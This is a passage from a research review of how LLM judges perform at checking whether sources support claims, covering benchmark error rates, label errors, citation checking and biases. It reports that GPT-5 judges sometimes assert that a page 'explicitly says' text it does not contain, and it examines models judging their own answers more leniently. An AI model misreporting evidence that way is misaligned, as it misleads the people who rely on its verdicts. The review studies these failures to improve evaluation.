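The order of the leading systems means little. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, combines the answers of three models and scored 79.51%, against 79.45% for nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval, 78.47% to 80.53%, includes the four best published scores. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises a system's overall average by 0.08 points, more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have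 seen them in training.

### Error rates by dataset

Hobbs and Hinson report false acceptance and false rejection rates for GauntletScore and for one of its components, an unidentified commercial decision model they call Reader A. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, so they have an interest in how it compares. The differences between datasets are informative whichever system is better.

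| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Unsupported claims | Reader A: false acceptance | Reader A: false rejection | GauntletScore: false acceptance | GauntletScore: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 57 of 558 | 63% | 3% | 42% | 5% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries | 172 of 726 | 53% | 2% | 42% | 9% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 731 of 3,702 | 49% | 30% | 41% | 40% |
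| ClaimVerify | Search engine answers | 299 of 1,088 | 45% | 8% | 31% | 14% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Meeting summaries | 150 of 772 | 35% | 3% | 27% | 12% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 273 of 558 | 25% | 24% | 15% | 35% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 790 of 1,911 | 25% | 5% | 11% | 10% |
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries based on given sources | 1,269 of 16,371 | 21% | 7% | 9% | 15% |
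| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 1,310 of 1,710 | 19% | 5% | 15% | 4% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia articles | 247 of 358 | 17% | 12% | 7% | 29% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot answers | 1,190 of 1,566 | 16% | 21% | 11% | 27% |
| **Average** | | | **33%** | **11%** | **23%** | **18%** |

On average, Reader A accepts a third of unsupported claims and rejects about a ninth of supported ones. Its false acceptance rate is higher than its false rejection rate on ten of the eleven datasets. The worst case is AggreFact-CNN, where a typical summary is mostly right but has one wrong detail. Most of the errors that GauntletScore caught and Reader A missed on this dataset were such details, including two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer the article never names.

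GauntletScore is stricter, partly because it accepts a claim only when its confidence is very high. It catches more unsupported claims than Reader A on every dataset but wrongly rejects more supported claims on ten of them. On WiCE it rejects 29% of supported claims. An error analysis by AI agents, which no person checked, found that the reason was often a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. Hobbs and Hinson tested a general-purpose frontier model on 2,992 of the claims, and it made each type of error at a rate of about 20%.

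Accuracy also tends to fall as sources get longer. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on sources under 200 words, 78.5% from 200 to 399 words, 74.2% from 400 to 799, and 74.7% at 800 or more. The mix of datasets differs between these groups, so length may not be the only cause.

### Equal scores with opposite errors

In October 2026 Liu and colleagues tested the five decision models and gpt-6-sol on five kinds of hallucination, with 9,852 items in all. For support by a source, the judges read the 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth, of which 943 contained something that the source contradicted or didn't support. Three judges had nearly the same balanced accuracy:

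| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |

At these rates, pplx missed about 297 of the 943 flawed responses and wrongly flagged about 55 of the 1,732 sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed about 56 and wrongly flagged about 499. When pplx flagged a response, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-6-sol. Estimating the share of flawed responses from the flags would give 26% with pplx and 52% with gpt-6-sol, whereas the labels give 35%.

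The other three judges did worse, with 75.8% for d1, 68.2% for clef and 64.0% for gpt-6-luna. Clef scores 87.3% on RAGTruth on the leaderboard, where judges check one claim at a time, so a good score on single claims doesn't guarantee a good score on whole responses. The drop was smaller for jev, from 87.0% to 82.5%. The longer text may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also used different instructions and possibly different versions of the models.

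A judge can also be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. Jev missed 81% of the contradictions in a set of reasoning chains, but when it checked whether responses followed instructions, it wrongly flagged 56% of those that did.

### Contradicted claims and absent ones

The false acceptance rate also depends on why a claim is unsupported. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested this on legal claims. Lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in parentheses, such as "(holding that...)", and readers expect the cited decision to support it. Demir and Canbaz had a language model write 849 supported claims in this style, based on 85 decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals.

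The model, which had access to the full decision, then altered these claims to make unsupported ones. Some contradict the decision, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing a view from the dissent to the majority. Others add details that aren't in the decision, such as a precedent, an argument or the length of a defendant's sentence. Of the benchmark's 3,396 claims, a quarter are supported, half contradict the decision and a quarter add details absent from it.

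Seven models read each decision in full and labelled the claims. Together they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the absent ones, and wrongly rejected 2.2% of the supported ones. All seven accepted absent claims more often than contradicted ones, though the size of the gap varied:

| Model | False acceptance of contradicted claims | False acceptance of absent claims |
|---|---|---|
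| gemini-3-flash-preview | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| glm-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| kimi-k2-thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| qwen3-235b | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Invented precedents were the hardest to catch. The models labelled 72% of them correctly on average, but llama-3.3-70b managed only 24%. One likely reason is that a judge can recognize a contradiction from a single passage, but has to read the whole decision to show that something is missing.

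A judge's overall false acceptance rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. This benchmark has two contradicted claims for every absent one, which gives a pooled rate of 8.0%. In the summaries that Ding and colleagues labelled, about 80% of the unfaithful sentences were additions with no basis in the source. With that mix, the same seven models would accept about 13% of unsupported claims, assuming that their false acceptance rates for the two kinds of error were the same on summaries.

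The benchmark's claims are synthetic, and natural errors may be easier or harder to detect. Gemini-3-flash-preview had the lowest overall false acceptance rate, but it also extracted the lawyers' examples that the claims were based on and apparently wrote the claims, so its result may be too favourable.

Some of the errors counted are also disputable. In one example, the decision mentions a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a), and the claim describes the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The description fits the statute, but those words don't appear in the decision, so Demir and Canbaz label the claim as absent. The NIST guidelines of 2011 let readers use background knowledge, so under them someone who knew the statute could reasonably accept the claim.

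### Errors in the human labels

All of these error rates are measured against benchmark labels, which may themselves be wrong because people make mistakes on this task too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators sorted sentences into four categories of support. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

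Seo and colleagues set out to find the bad labels. They drew 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, with about equal numbers labelled supported and unsupported. Checking all of them by hand would have taken too long, so they used language models to choose which to inspect:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
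2. Model judges checked whether the explanations were complete, coherent and faithful. Claims whose explanations passed all three checks went to people, which left 344.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each explanation and answered whether it was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

If both annotators found the explanation correct and saw nothing debatable, the claim counted as mislabelled. If both found the explanation wrong and saw nothing debatable, the claim counted as a model error. All other claims counted as ambiguous. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, and they reviewed 171 of the claims again to rule out careless mistakes.

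Seo and colleagues found 117 mislabelled claims (6.7% of 1,749), 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%) and 68 model errors. They warn against applying these rates to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced them.

Of the ambiguous claims, 38% were missing context and 30% had wording that could be read in more than one way. Another 20% required outside knowledge. For example, judging one claim from a football report requires knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same team. A further 10% depended on rounding or numerical precision.

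Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous claims into a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, into ClearFacts. They then compared judges on the original collection and on both new sets, leaving out the four models that had helped to find the errors. These are the macro F1 scores of some of the judges, with their ranks among nine in brackets:

| Judge | Original collection | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
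|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

MiniCheck beat o1 on the original collection but fell from second to fifth place after the clean-up. Bad labels could have led a developer choosing between the two to pick the wrong one.

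Labels can also be wrong because annotators missed an error. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original annotations with a refined version and examines 1,546 cases where they differ. In 676 of these, the original annotations marked no error and the refined ones marked at least one. For example, one source reports 100 people ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the response gives the figures as "100 passengers and 5 crew". Some of the RAGTruth responses that were labelled sound but that gpt-6-sol flagged may therefore contain real errors.

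### What label errors do to a score

Suppose that 6.7% of labels are wrong and that a judge is right 90% of the time, with its errors independent of the label errors. Its verdict matches the label if both are right, or if both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.933 + 0.10 × 0.067 ≈ 0.846

The judge has a measured accuracy of 84.6%, and even a perfect judge would reach only 93.3% because some of the labels are wrong. The best system on the leaderboard has a measured accuracy of 79.5%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 84%. Label errors at this rate would therefore explain between four and five of the 20.5 points it is missing.

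But this calculation uses plain accuracy. Label errors can lower balanced accuracy much more when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are truly supported and 100 are not, and that annotators mislabel 6.7% of each group. They would label about 60 supported claims as unsupported, along with 93 claims that are truly unsupported. A perfect judge would accept those 60 claims, so its false acceptance rate would appear to be 39%. Its false rejection rate would appear to be under 1%, and its balanced accuracy only 80%.

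On AggreFact-CNN, where 10% of claims are labelled unsupported, Reader A has a false acceptance rate of 63% and a false rejection rate of 3%. In Seo and colleagues' sample from that dataset, the clean-up cut the number of claims labelled unsupported from 47 to 21 and raised the number labelled supported from 47 to 62. If the leaderboard's 57 claims labelled unsupported have similar problems, many of the apparent false acceptances are correct verdicts.

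The same pattern appears across the leaderboard's datasets. Reader A's five highest false acceptance rates are on AggreFact-CNN, TofuEval-MediaSum, ExpertQA, ClaimVerify and TofuEval-MeetingBank. Seo and colleagues sampled about 50 claims labelled unsupported from each dataset. They relabelled or found ambiguous between 15 and 26 claims in each of these five samples, and between 1 and 9 in each of the other six. This suggests that bad labels inflate the false acceptance rates on those five datasets. Part of the match comes from how labels were selected for review, though, because annotators mostly saw labels that models had disputed, and models dispute more "unsupported" labels on datasets where they accept more claims.

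### Labels for a different question

A judge can also score badly because its instructions define an error differently from the labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* tests this with 900 answers that three small language models gave to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator labelled the answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

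Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. When told to check whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers as hallucinated and missed only 4 hallucinations. When told to check factual correctness instead, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. Its agreement with the same human labels rose from 57% to 86%. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement rose only from 86% to 88%, apparently because it had already accepted correct claims that were not in the reference under the first instructions.

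An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters was even more one-sided, wrongly flagging 468 answers and missing 6 that it should have flagged. Many of the wrong flags were probably correct as judgements of support, since a short reference can't entail a longer answer that adds true details, but they counted as errors because the labels recorded whether answers were true. The human labels are also limited, because the main results rely on a single annotator who didn't record when outside sources were needed.

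### Did the models bias the corrections?

Seo and colleagues re-examined a label only if at least one of four language models disagreed with it, so any wrong label that all four agreed with went uncorrected. The corrections could only move labels towards a verdict that one of the four models had given, which may have favoured judges that resemble those models.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, has the same bias. An ensemble of four language models judged 640 examples from four datasets in *TRUE*, and experts re-labelled only the examples where the ensemble disagreed with the original label. This could raise the ensemble's measured accuracy but not lower it. On BEGIN, a dataset of dialogue replies, the ensemble disagreed with 34.4% of the labels, and the experts found that 21.2% of all BEGIN labels were wrong, so its measured accuracy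 rose from 65.6% to 86.8%.

Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of the ranking, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. O1 comes from the same company as two of them and probably judges some claims the same way. Its GrayFacts score of 9.4 is far below chance. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model's verdict had differed from its label, so similar models' verdicts usually differ from the label too. This would also explain why Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, did better than o1. The selection may also partly explain MiniCheck's fall in the rankings.

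The annotators may also have deferred to the models, since they read the models' explanations before deciding. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used a similar design to test GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on two sets of news summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 disputed summaries and could see the original label and both models' reasons. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. Gemini's measured accuracy on the smaller dataset rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

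These corrections raised the share of summaries labelled unsupported from 51.9% to 56.2% on one dataset and from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% on the other. Seo and colleagues' clean-up of AggreFact-CNN had the opposite effect, more than halving the number of unsupported claims. Differences in the summaries and the original labelling rules could explain this, but the choice of models and what the reviewers saw may also have influenced which labels they changed.

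There are still good reasons to believe that many labels are wrong. Nahum and colleagues hid the original labels and the models' verdicts from their experts, who found errors in 6.2% to 21.2% of the labels, depending on the dataset. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who agreed on 75.7% of the examples before discussion and 93.2% after it. They overturned one label that marked the statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016 as inconsistent with a text that calls her the Democratic nominee for that year. *TRUE* also reported 10 labelling errors in 100 examples chosen at random, so selection by a model can't explain those errors.

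The evidence that the labels contain errors is stronger than the evidence for how much accuracy improves when they are corrected. In Nahum and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, but GPT-4 was part of the ensemble that chose which labels experts would review. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original datasets, fell from second to eighth of nine. It may have learned the annotators' mistakes, or it may have fallen because its own disagreements with the labels weren't used to choose examples for review. Having people re-label a random sample without seeing any verdicts would distinguish between the two explanations.

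Judges also make many real errors. Even on ClearFacts, o1 fell 14.6 points short of a perfect score, compared with 27.3 points on the original collection. By this rough measure, bad and disputed labels accounted for nearly half of its apparent error. The true share could be smaller if the annotators deferred to the models' explanations, or larger if wrong labels remain among the 1,405 claims they didn't inspect.

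## Systematic biases of entailment judges

A judge that makes mistakes at the same rates on every system's claims gets the totals wrong but can still rank the systems correctly. The judge in the invented example at the start has a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. If 20% of one system's claims are unsupported and 30% of another's are, it will flag about 22% and 28%. The gap shrinks, but with enough claims the judge will still rank the better system first.

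Errors that depend on how a claim is written are more harmful because they can make equally faithful systems look different. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of unsupported claims and rejects 4% of supported ones when a system copies closely from its source, but accepts 10% of unsupported claims and rejects 20% of supported ones when a system paraphrases. If 20% of each system's claims are unsupported, the judge flags 13% of the copier's claims and 34% of the paraphraser's. Judging more claims would not remove this false difference and would make it look more certain.

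Godbole and Jia reported results for six systems that summarize interviews. Human annotators labelled between 18.6% and 20.4% of each system's claims as unsupported, and no two systems differed significantly. A small MiniCheck model overestimated all six rates by 11 to 15 percentage points, but its estimates also showed no significant differences between systems. GPT-4-turbo's estimates were closer on average, but they were 6.3% for one system and 11% to 13% for the other five, with significant differences in 5 of the 15 possible pairs.

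### Copied text and paraphrase

Entailment models tend to accept claims that share many words with the source, as Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) noted in their survey of early checkers, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. Two of the survey's examples show why this is risky. "I am not having vacation in Hawaii" contradicts "I am having vacation in Hawaii", yet four of its six pairs of adjacent words also occur in the other sentence. "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" follows from "Obama was born in Hawaii", but they share no pairs of adjacent words.

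Godbole and Jia tested whether word overlap with the source biases judges, using the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. For each claim, they computed the share of its word pairs that appear in the source, then divided each task's claims into five groups, from least to most copied. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models with the human labels. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that were heavily copied. All five judges also wrongly rejected more supported claims when the wording was further from the source.

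Wording may not be the only cause, because the groups differ in other ways. An unsupported claim that copies most of its words from the source probably has only one wrong detail, which any reader would find hard to spot. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Edits that change only the wording give better evidence, and Godbole and Jia cite a study by Ramprasad and Wallace in which edits that kept a claim's meaning could be used to manipulate the judges' scores.

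Training on hard examples hasn't removed the bias. The MiniCheck models still have it, even though their synthetic training documents were meant to make word matching useless. Changing the threshold doesn't solve it either, because a stricter threshold catches more of the copied errors but also rejects more of the paraphrases, which judges already rejected too often. Godbole and Jia suggest sampling claims from every level of overlap when checking a judge by hand, which at least shows how large the bias is on a new dataset.

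### The right topic but the wrong page

A judge can also accept a claim merely because the source is about the same subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with citations from about 2,000 places in court opinions and 750 in legal briefs. Lawyers often cite a particular page of a decision, so Verma could create errors of different difficulty without rewriting any text. The easiest errors replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. Harder ones, used only for the opinions, replaced it with another case cited nearby. The hardest kept the case and changed only the page number.

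The judge received the passage, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page. It answered yes or no and gave a reason. Across 14 model configurations, judges caught 93% to 100% of citations to unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of citations to cases cited nearby, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of the wrong pages in briefs.

In one example, an opinion quotes an earlier decision as saying that statements must be analyzed in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364, which was correct, to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and stated that the page "explicitly says" something very similar to the quotation, although the page contains nothing like it.

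For about two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, its stated reason was that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" words that weren't there. A lawyer who read the reason without opening the page would probably be reassured. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted text appears nowhere on the page. A text search would have caught these, but it would probably also flag some good citations, such as those where a lawyer had shortened the quotation or it ran onto the next page.

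Verma then wrote a stricter prompt. It told the judge to look for quoted text on the page, to ask whether this particular page supports the claim, and not to write "expressly states" unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. These are the results for some of the models on court opinions:

| Judge | Wrong pages accepted: first prompt | Stricter prompt | Valid citations rejected: first prompt | Stricter prompt |
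|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 34% | 11% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 31% | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 40% | 27% | 13% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 49% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 32% | 11% | 14% |

Both changes occurred in all 14 configurations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical in general, but no more selective. But Youden's J, computed from the wrong-page errors and the valid citations, rose for 13 of the 14 configurations on court opinions and for 11 on briefs, so most of the judges became better at telling the two apart. Part of the gain may be specific to this test, since Verma designed the prompt after studying GPT-5's mistakes on it.

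The stricter prompt is worthwhile only if enough citations have the wrong page. With GPT-5, it catches about 13 more of every 100 wrong pages and rejects about 5 more of every 100 valid citations. If accepting a wrong page is as bad as rejecting a valid citation, the stricter prompt helps only when more than about 28% of citations have the wrong page. For Claude Opus 4.6, the threshold is about 6%.

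When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, it caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions instead of 49%, and its false rejection rate fell from 16% to 13%. The true miss rates may be a little lower for all the models, because a randomly chosen page can happen to support the claim. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with the presumed labels 84% to 88% of the time.

Another remedy is to have a program check the judge's reply. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system in which the judge must rate each passage separately and also give an overall verdict. The program accepts "supported" only if the judge rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and reported that the evidence covers the whole claim. Otherwise the verdict becomes "not enough information". Rules like these can only remove acceptances,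 so they may lower the false acceptance rate but can never lower the false rejection rate. They also depend on what the judge reports about the passages, so a judge that invents a supporting sentence would pass both checks.

### What the judge already believes

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that any prior leaning a language model has on a claim, which is common, affects its verdict on whether the source supports it. The models favoured claims that their training text seemed to attest, an effect the paper named attestation bias.

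One study first asked each model whether a claim was true, false or unknown, then paired the claim with a randomly chosen premise about the same people or places. For example, the claim that George Bush is a politician from Texas came with the premise that he resided in Texas, which doesn't support it. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly say that the premise supported the claim if they had recognized the claim as true. About a tenth of the random premises did support their claims, but that is too few to explain a doubling.

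Names seem to trigger the memory. When McKenna and colleagues replaced them with labels, so that "India exports rice" became "location X exports food Y", the bias shrank, but GPT-3.5's false rejection rate rose from 8% to 24%. Masking names also strengthened another bias, in which models accept a claim more readily if its verb is more common than the verb in the premise. This shortcut often works, because a specific word such as "sprint" is rarer than the general word "run" that it entails, but word frequency doesn't show whether a particular source supports a particular claim. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

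In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 13 newer judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference. In half of the trials, they replaced the reference with a false one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The candidate answer was also Bing Russell, so it matched, but the judge rejected it, explaining that the reference was wrong and the answer should have been Shere Khan.

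A judge that relies on its own beliefs can go wrong in two ways here. It can reject a false answer that matches the reference, or accept a true answer that doesn't. The table gives both rates for science questions whose references were swapped for random answers of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original references | True answers wrongly accepted after the swap | False answers wrongly rejected after the swap |
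|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 18.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 8.2% | 1.2% |

The judges' own beliefs appear to be the cause. Swapping in a wrong answer that the judge itself had given to the question hardly changed its accuracy. Judges also had more trouble with famous names than with obscure ones, and with settled facts than with facts that change quickly. Of the four datasets, they did worst on science questions.

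GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset, while GPT-4o's fell by up to 48.7. Lee and colleagues stress that larger models were not reliably better, which is true of the older models they compared, but reasoning clearly helped. On the science questions, Qwen3 30B lost 49 points without reasoning and 14 with it. When the reasoning version still erred, it mostly accepted true answers that the source did not support, which is the more worrying error for a judge meant to catch unsupported claims.

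Prompts helped GPT-4o much less. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference cut its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Worked examples had no effect, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, apparently because its reasoning disputed the reference. When the false references were plausible, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22 points to 18. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the source conflicts with common knowledge, but they did not test this.

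The false references in these tests openly contradict what the judge believes, which may alert a good judge to the conflict. When a source omits a true fact that appears in the response, the judge has no such conflict to notice. Some current models do seem to accept such facts as supported, as Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did in the labelling test in the previous section.

Models can judge claims using what they learned in training instead of evidence. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) gave a model 500 claims without evidence, and it marked 99 as supported and 133 as refuted. This is reasonable for a system that checks whether claims are true, but a judge of support should have answered "not enough evidence" every time.

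The instructions have to specify whether a judge may accept details that come from outside the source. Under the strict guidelines in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), a judge who knows that London is in England still can't count that detail as supported unless the selected sentences state it. The looser prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own answers, allows the response to use outside knowledge, "even if unverifiable", unless the task requires an answer based on the context.

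Researchers disagree about whether newer models will solve the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when GPT-4o as a judge disagreed with human annotators, it tended to favour its own knowledge. The paper warns that the bias may be worse in GPT-5.2, whose performance on another task suffered most when the context contradicted what it knew. But that task did not involve judging, and GPT-5's results in the swapped-reference test suggest the opposite. The paper also warns that the obvious remedy, training a model to follow its context blindly, may make it easier to attack with instructions hidden in a document.

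### Who wrote the answer, and how

Developers often use the same model to write answers and to judge them, which raises the concern that it will score its own answers too high. This is hard to test, because a model's own answers may get better scores by being better.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided this problem by planting errors. They took questions and passages from an existing dataset and had a language model change one important fact in every passage that mentioned it. For a question about the basketball player Caitlin Clark, the model changed a 48% rise in league attendance to a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged all the answers against the original passages, without being told what had been changed. The main analysis covers 275 questions.

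Judges did look worse on some writers' answers than on others'. Between 20% and 22% of the flags on Grok's answers counted as false alarms, compared with 6% to 11% on GPT's. The reason becomes clearer when the verdicts are grouped by what the answer did:

| What the answer did | Answers | Verdicts that flagged an error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the planted error | 405 | 85% |
| Gave both the original and the planted fact | 45 | 65% |
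| Gave the original fact from memory | 14 | 0% |
| Pointed out that the evidence conflicted | 18 | 91% |
| Refused, or said the evidence was insufficient | 134 | 38% |
| Was off the point or unusable | 202 | 4% |

Grok refused or reported insufficient evidence in 25% of its answers, Gemini in 18% and GPT in 5%. Judges flagged many refusals that did not contain the planted error, so Grok's answers produced more apparent false alarms. Comparing judges across writers would therefore mix up this difference with any favouritism.

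The high rates of apparent false alarms for refusals and reported conflicts probably don't show that judges penalize honest caution. A reviewer checked 25 of the apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the answer contained some other error, two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. The test design also creates errors of this type, because the writer sees altered passages and the judge sees only the originals. An answer may accurately report a conflict that doesn't exist in the originals. In normal use, the writer and the judge see the same passages.

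The low detection rate for answers that gave both the true and the false fact is a more practical concern. The judge found no error in about a third of its verdicts on them, so a writer that hedges by giving both figures may get the false one past the judge, but there were only 45 such answers.

Selvam and Ghosh measured self-preference by taking the verdict of the model that wrote each answer and subtracting the average of the other two judges' verdicts on that answer. The effect was close to zero on answers that repeated the planted error. Models were 0.5 percentage points less likely to flag their own answers than the other judges were, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely.

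The results for single models are less meaningful because they can also reflect how strict each judge is. Gemini was 6.0 points more likely than the other judges to catch the planted error in its own answers, but it was also the strictest judge of the other models' answers. GPT was 3.8 points less likely than the other judges to catch the error in its own answers. Averaging across the three models largely cancels these differences in strictness, because each model judges both its own answers and those of the other models.

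The one clear difference was that, on answers that avoided the planted error, models flagged their own answers 4.3 percentage points less often than other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh don't consider this self-leniency, because the label recorded only the planted error while judges were looking for any error. But their review can also support the opposite reading. If nearly all of the flags on these answers are correct, a model that flags fewer of its own answers is missing real errors. The evidence is thin either way, since only one person reviewed the cases. That reviewer also found no missed errors in 31 answers that judges had passed, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

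Other evidence suggests that self-preference is weak when a judge has a source to check against. Selvam and Ghosh cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found no significant self-preference in answers based on retrieved facts, although judges do show it in open-ended comparisons of style and quality. Using a different company's model as the judge is therefore a modest precaution. It won't remove the effects of writing style, and it may change the error rates more than self-preference does. For example, replacing GPT with Gemini as the judge of GPT's answers raised the share of planted errors caught from 78% to 86%, but it also raised the share of flags that counted as false alarms from 6% to 11%.

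A judge's bias may also depend on the size of the model that wrote the response. On one set of news summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among small models by 7.3 points, but overestimated the lowest rate among large models by only 0.8 points. A developer relying on this judge would think small models had more room for improvement than they did.

### Cues in the claim alone

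A judge can sometimes guess the label from the claim alone. McKenna and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers on only the claims from several NLI datasets. The classifiers still learned patterns that helped predict the labels.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists some of these patterns. In its data, 93% of claims containing "at least" and 89% of those containing "are outdoors" are entailed, while 93% of claims containing "a sad" and 75% of those containing "waiting for" are neutral. We would expect such cues when crowd workers write claims to fit a given label. The easiest way to write a claim that is definitely true is to be vague, while a claim that might be true needs an added detail, such as a feeling or a purpose.

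A judge that had learned these cues would be too lenient with vague claims and too strict with specific ones. As with attestation bias, its verdict would depend more on the claim than on the source. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) traces attestation bias to the text a model reads in pretraining, and claim-only cues to the labelled examples used to train a classifier. Classifiers trained on NLI data should therefore be more affected by these cues than general models that are only prompted. It is unknown how much the cues affect current judges of summaries and cited answers.

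The usual remedy is to pair each claim with one source that supports it and another that doesn't, so that a judge can't predict the label from the claim alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses a language model to write new premises for this purpose. MiniCheck's synthetic documents serve the same purpose, but its models also learned from ordinary NLI examples and could still have picked up cues from those.

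Developers can check for claim-only cues and attestation bias together by giving the judge each claim with an unrelated source. Almost every verdict should be "unsupported". If the judge still accepts some claims, replacing the names in them with invented ones helps separate the causes. Acceptances that disappear were probably based on remembered facts, and those that remain are more likely to come from the wording.

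## Confidence scores, repeated runs and panels of judges

Many judges return a probability with each verdict, which a developer might use to find verdicts that are probably wrong. Running a judge several times, or having several judges vote, might also cancel out some errors. These methods help less than one might expect, because judges are often confident when they are wrong and different judges tend to make the same mistakes.

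### What a probability should mean

If a judge returns a probability p that the source supports a claim, its confidence in its verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. To test calibration, researchers usually sort verdicts into groups with similar confidence and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE).

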